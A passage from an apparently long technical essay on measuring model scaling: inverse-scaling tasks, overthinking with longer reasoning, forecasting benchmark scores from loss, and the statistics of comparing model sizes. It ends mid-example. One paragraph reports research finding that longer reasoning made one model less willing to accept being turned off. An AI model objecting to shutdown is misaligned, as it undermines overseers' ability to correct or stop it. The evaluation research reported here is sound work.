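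Among 99 entries, the same test would flag about five by chance, and contestants had presumably dropped other ideas before entering. The private model families were the main protection against such false results, because a fall caused by lucky answers from GPT-3 would have little reason to recur in Anthropic's or DeepMind's models. If each family had a 5% chance of a false fall and the errors were independent, two further families would both repeat it only once in 400 cases.

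Different model families answer the same questions, however, so their errors are not fully independent. If a contestant discarded every example that the largest GPT-3 model got right, other large models might also do badly on the remaining examples. To account for this, reviewers considered under the judging criteria whether the examples represented the whole task, and whether scores would still fall with model size if someone rebuilt the dataset from its description. A weaker fall in the rebuilt version was acceptable for a third prize.

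The protection was weaker for revised entries, because the private model families were no longer completely unseen. First-round contestants received results from the private models and could revise their entries for the second round, and two first-round winners updated their datasets.

The PaLM results are a cleaner retest because they came after the contest. The 62-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one on ten of the eleven tasks, while chance alone would give five or six. One of the ten differences, on Hindsight Neglect, is within sampling error, although the 8-billion-parameter model scored far lower on that task. The winning tasks' downward trends therefore were not just chance results selected from 99 submissions.

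In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) retested the ten multiple-choice winners on smaller models, using eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points during training. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, accuracy fell significantly with model size on only three tasks: Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. Accuracy rose with size on the typo-copying task, and size had no significant effect on the other six.

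Some falls probably did not appear because the largest models tested were too small. The largest Pythia model used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, and in many other families NeQA scores dropped below chance only above roughly 10^22. Michaelov and Bergen point out that the prize paper's 13- and 52-billion-parameter Anthropic models began to get worse at NeQA, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown during training. They also found that the four proposed causes did not separate the tasks with clear falls from the others. Their regression treats checkpoints of one training run as separate observations, so it probably overstates the statistical significance of the three falls it found.

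### Longer reasoning instead of larger models

A reasoning model's accuracy can also change with the number of tokens it writes before answering, often called test-time compute. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as this number grows. In one set-up, they gave the model a token budget in the prompt and told it to use the whole budget. In another, they let the model choose how many tokens to write, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

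The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. One to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities separate the statement from the question. The right answer is always 2. On 2,500 questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With no set reasoning length and five distracting sentences, the open model DeepSeek R1 had an accuracy of 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. Claude models still lost accuracy when the prompt said they didn't have to use the whole reasoning budget.

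When the researchers used irrelevant sentences about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead, accuracy dropped by at most about 2 points, so the type of distraction evidently matters. In another version, they worded trivial questions like famous puzzles. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distracting sentences to these questions tended to improve accuracy, most of all for o3, perhaps because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

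On a more realistic task, the models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed the effect for every model except o3-mini.

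The two set-ups gave opposite results on 200 logic puzzles in which a model works out who has which property from a list of clues. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. When the prompt set the budget, more reasoning raised accuracy for four models, and the results for the other five were too noisy to show a trend. (The main text describes R1's accuracy as falling here too, while the summary table and an appendix do not.)

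Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length. Another explanation is that a model writes more because it is already struggling. Suppose a model gets stuck on 30% of its attempts at a puzzle. Stuck attempts are always the longest and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 90% of the time. Among five attempts, the shortest will then be right about 90% of the time and the longest about 48%, even if extra reasoning does no harm. Results with a set budget are better evidence about the effect of length, because the researcher decides how much reasoning to ask for.

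The choice of tasks also affects these results. The researchers built new tasks because they had found little or no decline on four existing arithmetic tests and on most of the prize tasks. They also ran 15 sets of safety questions on the nine models, 135 combinations in all, and focused on one set, about whether a model would object to being turned off, because its trends were clear. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

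A 13-point fall on 953 questions is too large to be sampling error, even for the most striking of 135 results. However, the wording of the prompt changed along with the budget, from "don't think" through "think harder" to "ultrathink", so part of the fall could come from the wording. A rerun with the same instruction at every budget would test this.

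## How well test loss predicts benchmark scores

Developers can forecast a large model's test loss from small models, but they usually want its benchmark scores. Many therefore forecast the loss, then convert it into a score. This works well for averages over many benchmarks and for some individual benchmarks. On many others, the small models' scores have no regular relationship with loss.

### From size to loss to score

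The developer first forecasts the loss with a scaling law, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The developer then fits a curve of score against loss to the small models and reads off the score at the forecast loss. The second step assumes that models with the same loss get about the same score whatever their size, as Du and colleagues found for three models trained on the same text.

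For the second step, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used the formula

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Err is the average share of wrong answers on a set of benchmarks, and L is the loss on C4, a collection of web text. The constant ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ determine how quickly the error falls below ε as the loss decreases. If γ is 1, the gap between the error and ε doubles each time the loss falls by 0.69 nats, for example from 5 to 10 to 20 percentage points.

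Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted a curve relating test loss to average benchmark error using six small models, then used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 point. Training the large model took about 20 times as much compute as training the six small ones combined.

That forecast was for an average over 17 tasks, and averaging cancels much of the forecast error on single tasks. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about 4 points in unrelated directions, the forecast of the average misses by only about 1. The researchers also chose the 17 tasks from a collection of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This rule excludes tasks on which small models score too close to chance to show a trend. Gadre and colleagues say that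 a model's error on an individual task can be difficult to predict.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* describes a similar test on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers hid the results of the larger models and tried to predict them from training compute using an S-shaped curve. The average error was 6 points over a tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts made only from low-scoring models missed steep rises.

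### Errors on single benchmarks

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on individual benchmarks. They used the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, instead of the loss on ordinary text. Their second step is an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L_0)))

L_0 is the loss at which the curve is steepest, k determines how steep it is, and a and b set its lowest and highest values. For MMLU, the fitted curve rises from 26%, close to chance, at high loss to 100% at low loss.

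A "ladder" of 16 small models was used to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data. Training it took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large models combined. All questions were in the full-text form. The table gives the prediction errors in percentage points, next to the standard error calculated from the number of questions and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

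| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error | Forecast error, 7B | Forecast error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

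The forecasts were off by about 4 points on average for both models. The small number of questions cannot explain the worst forecasts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error was about 7 standard errors on ARC Challenge and 11 on ARC Easy. On OpenBookQA it was only a little over 2, so chance may account for much of that error.

On ARC Easy, each step contributed about half of the 8-point error. The first formula overestimated the loss by 13%, and the second would have predicted an accuracy about 4 points too low even with the model's true loss. On SocialIQA, the two errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was accurate partly by luck. The second formula's relative error was 2.0% with the forecast loss but 4.7% with the true loss.

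Bhagia and colleagues connect large errors with checkpoint noise. Across ten benchmarks, fluctuation in the loss between checkpoints had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. The correlation is this high mostly because of WinoGrande, which they left out of their main eight benchmarks. Without WinoGrande, the values in their table give a correlation of only about 0.33.

The average error fell from 3.8 to 2.0 points for the smaller target model and from 4.2 to 3.5 for the larger one when the researchers used the loss on ordinary text (C4) instead of the loss on the correct answers. They still recommend the loss on the answers, because it gave better forecasts on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest tests, and because C4 may have little in common with the subject of a new benchmark.

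The ladder could not predict scores in the letter form, because its models were too small to answer by letter. During each large model's training, letter scores on all the benchmarks rose sharply at about the same step, which suggests that they all depended on the same skill of answering in that format. To forecast the final letter scores on MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the other large model's. These forecasts were accurate to within half a point but took far more compute than the ladder.

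### How many benchmarks follow a regular curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17. On 18 of the 46 (39%), scores followed a simple curve in the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores get worse as the loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
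- noisy, where scores improve but with a lot of scatter
- trendless, where scores show no clear direction
- breakthrough, where scores stay low and then rise sharply

The curves also depend on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code in 100 languages, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better at the same loss on C4, while the C4 models looked better at the same loss on code.

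The two plots show the same models and benchmark scores and differ only in the horizontal axis. C4 models appear to do surprisingly well for their loss on code, probably because C4 contains very little code and RedPajama contains a lot. A C4 model would then have a higher loss on code than a RedPajama model that is equally good at HellaSwag. A curve of score against loss may therefore predict the scores of larger models trained on the same data, but a higher curve doesn't reliably mean better training data.

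Trends can also differ between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre and colleagues with those from *DataDecide* on ten shared tasks, and highlighted three where the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. The two groups used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options, which raises the chance level. On MMLU, scores rose in both, but the curves differed in noise and shape.

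BoolQ looked trendless in *DataDecide*'s results because the models covered too small a range of losses. The trend was clearer among Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range. (Lourie and colleagues left SocialIQA out of their analysis because the testing software that Gadre and colleagues used had contained wrong answer labels.)

### What may lie behind the other 61%

The narrow range of model sizes probably explains many of the 28 irregular curves, although Lourie and colleagues did not measure how many would become regular with longer tests or larger models. Of Gadre and colleagues' 104 models, 95 had at most 411 million parameters. Judging by the rule they used to select their 17 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on the other 29. Most scores on those tasks were probably near chance, where even a regular S-shaped curve looks flat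 or noisy.

Small tests make this worse. On 100 questions, a rise of 5 points across a whole model family is only about one standard error.

Part of the 61% also depends on what counts as a regular curve. Lourie and colleagues put a task in the breakthrough group if an S-shaped curve fits it better than their simple curve, but Bhagia and colleagues use an S-shaped curve as their standard formula. A single S-shaped curve can fit a breakthrough task across the whole range, but a developer whose models are all on the flat part of the curve cannot tell where the rise will begin.

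Sampling error cannot explain scores that get steadily worse by many standard errors. A narrow range of models could still matter, because scores that fall at first may rise in larger models. The 39% is therefore a fair estimate of how often a developer would find predictable improvement with these models and tests, but not of how many skills improve predictably. Lourie and colleagues similarly limit their claim to current practice and say better methods may overcome the problem.

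### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy from training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, which for multiple-choice tests they rescale so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

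Q = (accuracy − chance level)/(1 − chance level)

If α is 0.3, −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so a model that starts at Q = 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75% over four such increases. With only two constants, the formula produces a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. It has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match, with training compute in place of the parameter count.

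The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, at 20 training tokens per parameter, and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 0.7 on ARC Challenge, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test on which the models scored low, the error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

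Krajewski and colleagues also tried two versions of the two-step method on the same runs. Their average errors were 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. This 1.5 does not match the 2.0 above, although both are reported as averages over all the benchmarks. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models well but still gave poor forecasts. They conclude that the second step amplifies errors from the first.

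Bhagia and colleagues had instead found that predicting accuracy in one step was less reliable than predicting it in two. However, their one-step formula had seven constants, fitted to the final results of only 16 models. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula did not depend on model size. A formula with two constants is much less likely to fail in this way.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct formula under easier conditions, so their results do not refute Lourie and colleagues. They used twelve popular benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part of each curve. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, their models scored at chance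 on mathematics and programming, and only eight benchmarks remained usable. They say forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

### Giving small models part of the solution

If small models score near zero, neither approach has a trend to extend. On the Delphi models, van Adrichem and colleagues tried the two-step method, using bits per byte on GSM8K's worked solutions as the loss. When they fitted it to the small models alone, it predicted a score near zero for the largest model, an error of 16 to 24 points. The loss improved smoothly, but the second step had only near-zero scores to fit. Adding stronger models from other developers gave it higher scores to fit, but small errors in the forecast loss still caused large errors in accuracy. A developer training the strongest model so far would also have no such models to add.

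One solution is to make the benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. A third uses a stronger "teacher" model, which can see the solution, to influence the choice of each token. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K.

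They then fit one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β_1 · log C + β_2 · H + β_3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

F is a floor, B and A are the lower and upper ends of an S-shaped curve, and the β values are fitted constants. For model families with unknown training compute, C is the number of parameters. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers set H to zero.

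The formula treats a hint as equivalent to some amount of extra scale. Suppose a 10^20 FLOP model needs to see 75% of the solution to reach 30% accuracy, and a 10^21 FLOP model needs 50%. If each tenfold increase in compute continues to reduce the hint needed by 25 percentage points, a 10^22 FLOP model will need 25% and a 10^23 FLOP model will need none. This forecast is possible even if the two smaller models both score zero on the original test.

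The forecasts covered five model families and three benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions). Hints reduced the median error from 21 points with a standard curve to 4.3. They helped most when the standard curve had almost nothing to fit. Using the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME. The model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was 3 points off. These results exclude combinations of model family and benchmark in which all models scored zero or all scored above zero.

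A forecast that used a teacher model and Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score, while the standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low. The test used 256 problems, so the large model's score has a standard error of 2.7 points, about the size of the first forecast's error.

Hints require a correct worked solution to each problem, with the final answer removed so that the model cannot copy it. The teacher method, as tested, also needs access to both models' token probabilities and a stronger teacher that uses the same tokens. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the solutions came from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger than the models being tested. To forecast an ability that no existing model has, a developer would probably need people to write the solutions.

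Hints must also reveal differences between the models. As a control, the researchers replaced each model's answer with the correct one with probability H. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) times the original accuracy, so models that start at zero all score H, and the hints add no information. Even useful hints may not help the weakest models enough. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the entire solution except the answer.

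Hints don't remove the differences between training runs either. With a teacher, forecasts for the Delphi family were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged the available seeds at each size (usually three), and by 10.2 points when they used only one.

### Do past gains predict future gains?

A simpler forecast assumes that tasks on which models have recently improved quickly will keep doing so. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published results for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one. The correlation between the two gains across tasks was about zero on both BIG-Bench and MMLU, and converting Gopher's scores to log-odds did not change this.

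Commenters pointed out that many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so their scores are very noisy. The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. This is correct if noise is all there is. Let d_1 and d_2 be a task's two true gains, and let e_1, e_2 and e_3 be the errors in the small, medium and large models' scores. The measured gains are

g_1 = d_1 + e_2 − e_1

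g_2 = d_2 + e_3 − e_2

If the medium model scores 5 points too high by luck, the first gain is 5 points too large and the second is 5 points too small. When the errors are independent of each other and of the true gains, the covariance of the measured gains is

Cov(g_1, g_2) = Cov(d_1, d_2) − Var(e_2)

Suppose every task has the same true gains and all scores have the same error variance v. The covariance between consecutive gains is then −v and the variance of each measured gain is 2v, so their correlation is −0.5. The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation, and the differences between their scores were probably mostly noise.

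By the same formula, if the measured correlation is zero, the covariance of the true gains equals the variance of the medium model's error. The true gains are therefore positively correlated unless that error is negligible. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, so its variance is 25. If both true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points across tasks, a measured correlation of zero implies a true correlation of 25/49, or about 0.5. One commenter made this argument by saying there was just enough signal to counteract the noise.

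The author thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel exactly every time, but they only have to cancel roughly. With MMLU's 57 subjects, a true correlation of zero can by chance give a measured correlation anywhere between about −0.26 and +0.26. One of the PaLM comparisons had an R² of 0.04, which means a correlation of magnitude 0.2, and a commenter thought the PaLM results were actually positively correlated.

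Noise also has less effect on the correlation when the second jump in model size is large, as it was from 7 to 280 billion parameters. Suppose the true gains are unrelated and vary by 2 points in the first step and 12 in the second, and each score has the same error of 5 points. The expected correlation is then −0.24, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 57 subjects. The published correlations therefore don't show whether the true gains are unrelated or moderately related.

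All three models answer the same questions, so their scores share some sampling error, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This reduces how much sampling error lowers the correlation between gains. However, a ceiling on scores can also lower the correlation. If the medium model already scores 90% on a task, there is little room for a second large gain, so even the true gains can be negatively related.

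Randomly splitting each task's questions into two halves would remove most of the ambiguity. The first gain would be measured on one half and the second on the other, so the same sampling error in the medium model's score would no longer raise one gain and lower the other. Luck in that model's training run would still affect both halves, and removing it would require a second run with a different seed.

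## How to test a trend across model sizes

A developer might test five models from one family, with 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 mathematics problems with open answers. Suppose they score 40, 44, 38, 52 and 60%, and the developer claims that skill falls between 1 and 2 billion parameters and jumps between 2 and 4 billion. To check these claims, an evaluator has to decide how many questions, training runs and answers to use, and what kind of curve would count as a jump.

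The evaluator should start with new questions. The developer noticed the dip and the jump on the original 100 questions, and a retest on those would again include the lucky and unlucky answers that may have produced them. The evaluator should also choose the prompt before seeing any results, check that the smallest model can follow the answer format, and record a continuous metric, such as bits per byte, alongside accuracy.

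An easy way to check the procedure is to compare two independent samples of answers from the same model, as Jerry Kaplan does. The true difference is zero, so if such comparisons produce significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the error estimate is too small.

### Comparing two models question by question

Let s_A,i and s_B,i be the scores of models A and B on question i, and let d_i = s_B,i − s_A,i. The average of d_i over n questions is the difference between the two benchmark scores. In a paired comparison, Miller treats these differences as the data and computes their standard error:

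SE = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2·Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance between two models' per-question scores is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and zero if each model answers a separate set. When both scores have variance v and correlation r, the variance of their difference, Var(d), is 2v(1 − r). Near 50% accuracy, v is 0.25, so Var(d) is 0.50 for separate sets of questions and 0.25 for shared questions with a correlation of 0.5.

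With right-or-wrong scores, d_i is zero whenever both models are right or both are wrong, so only the questions on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose that on the original test, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 16 problems that the 2-billion-parameter model missed, and missed 10 that the larger model solved. The dip is 6 points, Var(d) is 0.26 − 0.06², and the standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 if the pairing is ignored. The dip is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

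For the jump, suppose the 4-billion-parameter model alone solved 21 problems and the 2-billion-parameter model alone solved 7. The difference of 14 points is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally good. (If the questions come in groups, the evaluator needs the clustered version of this standard error.)

A correlation of 0.5 is a realistic assumption. Wang found that on most benchmarks, with one answer per question, Var(d) for two models with similar scores is about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. That is half what it would be if the models answered separate questions, so pairing usually makes the standard error about 30% smaller without requiring more questions. This reduction also explains why the significance threshold on HumanEval fell from 11 to 8 points.

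### How many questions are enough

At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference δ of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured difference scatters around it. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so δ = 2.80·SE. Inserting the formula for SE and solving for n gives

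n = 2.80² · Var(d)/δ²

To detect a 3-point difference near 50% accuracy with 80% power, the evaluator needs 7.84 × 0.50/0.03², or about 4,400 questions, for each model if the models answer separate sets. If both models answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 2,200 questions are enough. The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given length can detect at that power.

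| Questions | Separate questions | Shared questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 2,200 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 4,400 | 3 points | 2 points |

Miller works through a similar example, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. His number is lower because he assumes continuous scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which vary less than right-or-wrong scores. If questions are scored right or wrong and accuracy is near 50%, 1,000 questions would not be enough to detect that difference.

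Researchers knew about this problem before the current generation of benchmarks. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined the tests in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tasks. They estimated that one of these tests, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and had 1,725 test examples, could reliably detect improvements of at least 1.6 points over the best model. The improvements that papers claimed averaged 0.6 points. They also predicted that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate statistical power.

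Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from tests with low power tend to exaggerate the true difference. Suppose the true difference is 3 points and the evaluator uses 300 shared questions, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Only measured differences above 5.7 points are then significant. This happens about 18% of the time, and every significant result in the right direction is at least 1.9 times the true difference. The developer's 14-point jump came from 100 questions, so a retest will probably find a smaller jump.

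In this example, the evaluator decides that a 3-point dip would matter and collects 2,200 new questions.

### Dividing the budget among runs, questions and answers

The calculation so far compares two particular trained models. A claim about model size also has to allow for luck in training. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates these sources of error for game-playing agents in small grid worlds, using a standard method from educational testing. The same formula works for language models. With R training runs at each of two sizes, n shared questions and K answers per question, the variance of the measured difference between the sizes is

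Var = σ²_run/R + σ²_question/n + σ²_run×question/(R·n) + σ²_answer/(R·n·K)

The first term comes from differences in overall performance between runs. The second comes from differences between questions in how much the larger size gains, and it drops out if the claim concerns only the questions in the test. The third comes from differences between runs in which questions are hard, and the last comes from random sampling of answers.

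To see which plan reduces the standard error most, suppose the last three variances are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.18, which add up to 0.25, as in the paired comparison above. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in points, when the true accuracies of runs at one size have a standard deviation of 2 points or 0.5 points. Each of the last three plans uses four times as many answers as the first.

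| Plan | Run deviation 2 points | Run deviation 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run per size, 300 questions, 1 answer each | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 answers to each question | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,200 questions | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 runs per size | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Adding runs helps more than adding questions when results vary a lot between runs; otherwise, adding questions helps more. Collecting extra answers to the same questions never beats collecting the same number of answers to new questions, because a new question reduces three of the four terms and an extra answer reduces only one. Extra answers are still the best choice when new questions are expensive or nobody can write more of them, as with research-level mathematics.

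Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, turn this into a rule for the score of a single model. If a new question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a, the best number of answers per question is

K = √(σ²_answer · c_q / (σ²_question · c_a))

One study tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five answers to each problem. For the typical model, five answers per problem would be the best plan only if a problem cost at least about 88 times as much as an answer. Collecting unlimited answers to the same problems would have narrowed the typical confidence interval by only 14%.

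Zhou and colleagues' result seems to contradict Wang's finding that averaging several answers helps a great deal. The results differ partly because Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, at which models mostly repeat their answers, and partly because they studied single scores, for which extra answers help less than for the difference between two models.

Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, where sampling the model's answers adds little noise. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls first on new questions and then on new prompt wordings.

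Lowering the temperature instead of averaging repeated answers can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can remove the sampling noise without this increase by using the probability of the correct token as the score.

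The evaluator has to average the answers to each question before computing the error. Zhou and colleagues found that treating the five answers to each question as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new questions. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to rank.

To use these formulas, the evaluator needs rough values for the variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating them from a pilot with two or three answers per question. The evaluator can also use other people's results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that public results from a handful of other systems on SWE-bench were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new system.

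Reducing each training run to a yes-or-no verdict greatly increases the number of runs needed to detect a difference. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that about ten pairs of runs would detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Detecting the same gap from the verdict "has acquired the task" would take about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in the verdict was evaluation noise. An evaluator looking for emergence should therefore compare success rates instead of counting which models "have" the ability.

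### When only one large run is affordable

If the scores of repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer trains one model per size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many questions the models answer. The evaluator can then reliably detect only differences of 7.9 points or more. Training four models at the smaller size and one at the larger lowers this threshold to 6.3 points, and training four at each size lowers it to 4.0.

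An evaluator with only one large model can measure how much results vary between runs at smaller sizes, but has to assume that the variation is similar at the large size. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web text for training, calls this common practice. It trained five models with 400 million parameters on each of two text collections. Every model trained on the first collection beat every model trained on the second. The gap between the single runs in its main results was 14% larger than the gap between the five-run averages.

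The spread of scores across the large run's late checkpoints also gives a rough estimate of seed noise. Heineman and colleagues use this method, but it can't show whether a skill appears in some runs and not in others.

The evaluator can also make a narrower claim, limited to the particular models tested. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To support claims about the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times. They also proposed a version of the bootstrap that resamples both the training runs and the questions, so that its intervals account for both sources of error.

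When repeated runs are compared with a single fixed model, the interval includes the variation between the repeated runs but not the variation that would come from retraining the fixed model. If several 4-billion-parameter runs are compared with one 8-billion-parameter run, the result can support the claim that this particular 8-billion-parameter model beats typical 4-billion-parameter models, but not that another 8-billion-parameter run would too. The method also needs more than a few runs, because with three, resampling underestimates the variance between runs by about a third on average.

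In the example, the evaluator trains two more models at 2 billion parameters and two more at 4 billion, because the jump is between those sizes. On the 2,200 new questions, their average scores are 41% and 51%. If scores at each size have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Three runs per size give only a rough estimate of that deviation, so the evaluator replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the t-distribution value for four degrees of freedom. The interval for the gain is therefore roughly 5 to 15 points.

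The dip has shrunk to one point, from 42% for the 1-billion-parameter model to an average of 41% at 2 billion. Comparing the smaller model with one 2-billion-parameter model that scored 41% gives a standard error of 1.1 points from the questions, and an interval for the change from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 1.1. This rules out a large fall between these two trained models, but an evaluator claiming that the curve is flat should set the largest acceptable change in advance. Jerry Kaplan sets such limits before testing whether a model has stayed the same.

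### Was the rise sudden?

The 4-billion-parameter models are clearly better than the 2-billion-parameter ones, but a smooth trend would also produce a gain. Wei and colleagues define a gain as emergent only if it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results. The evaluator can test this by fitting several trend curves to the scores of all but the largest model and checking which curve predicts the largest model's score.

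Let x be the number of doublings in size from the smallest model and z the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). Three simple trend models are

- no trend: z = a
- a smooth curve: z = a + b·x
- a curve with a bend: z = a + b·max(0, x − c)

A straight line in z corresponds to an S-shaped curve in accuracy. The third model is flat up to x = c, then rises at a constant rate. For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator would first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

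Suppose four models score 40, 42, 41 and 51% on the new questions, in order of size, and a fifth, larger model scores 61%. The four smaller models are too few to test the bend, because the first three are on the flat part and only the fourth is above it. A line that bends at 2 billion parameters and then rises gently passes through the fourth point, and so does a line that bends at 3.7 billion and rises ten times as steeply. Both lines fit the smaller models equally well, but the first predicts 61% for the largest model and the second predicts 98%.

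Testing more sizes around the supposed jump solves this problem. The evaluator trains models with 2.8 and 5.7 billion parameters, half a doubling on either side of 4 billion, and they score 46% and 56%. Three points then lie on the rising part and determine where it starts and how steep it is. The table gives the forecasts for the largest model.

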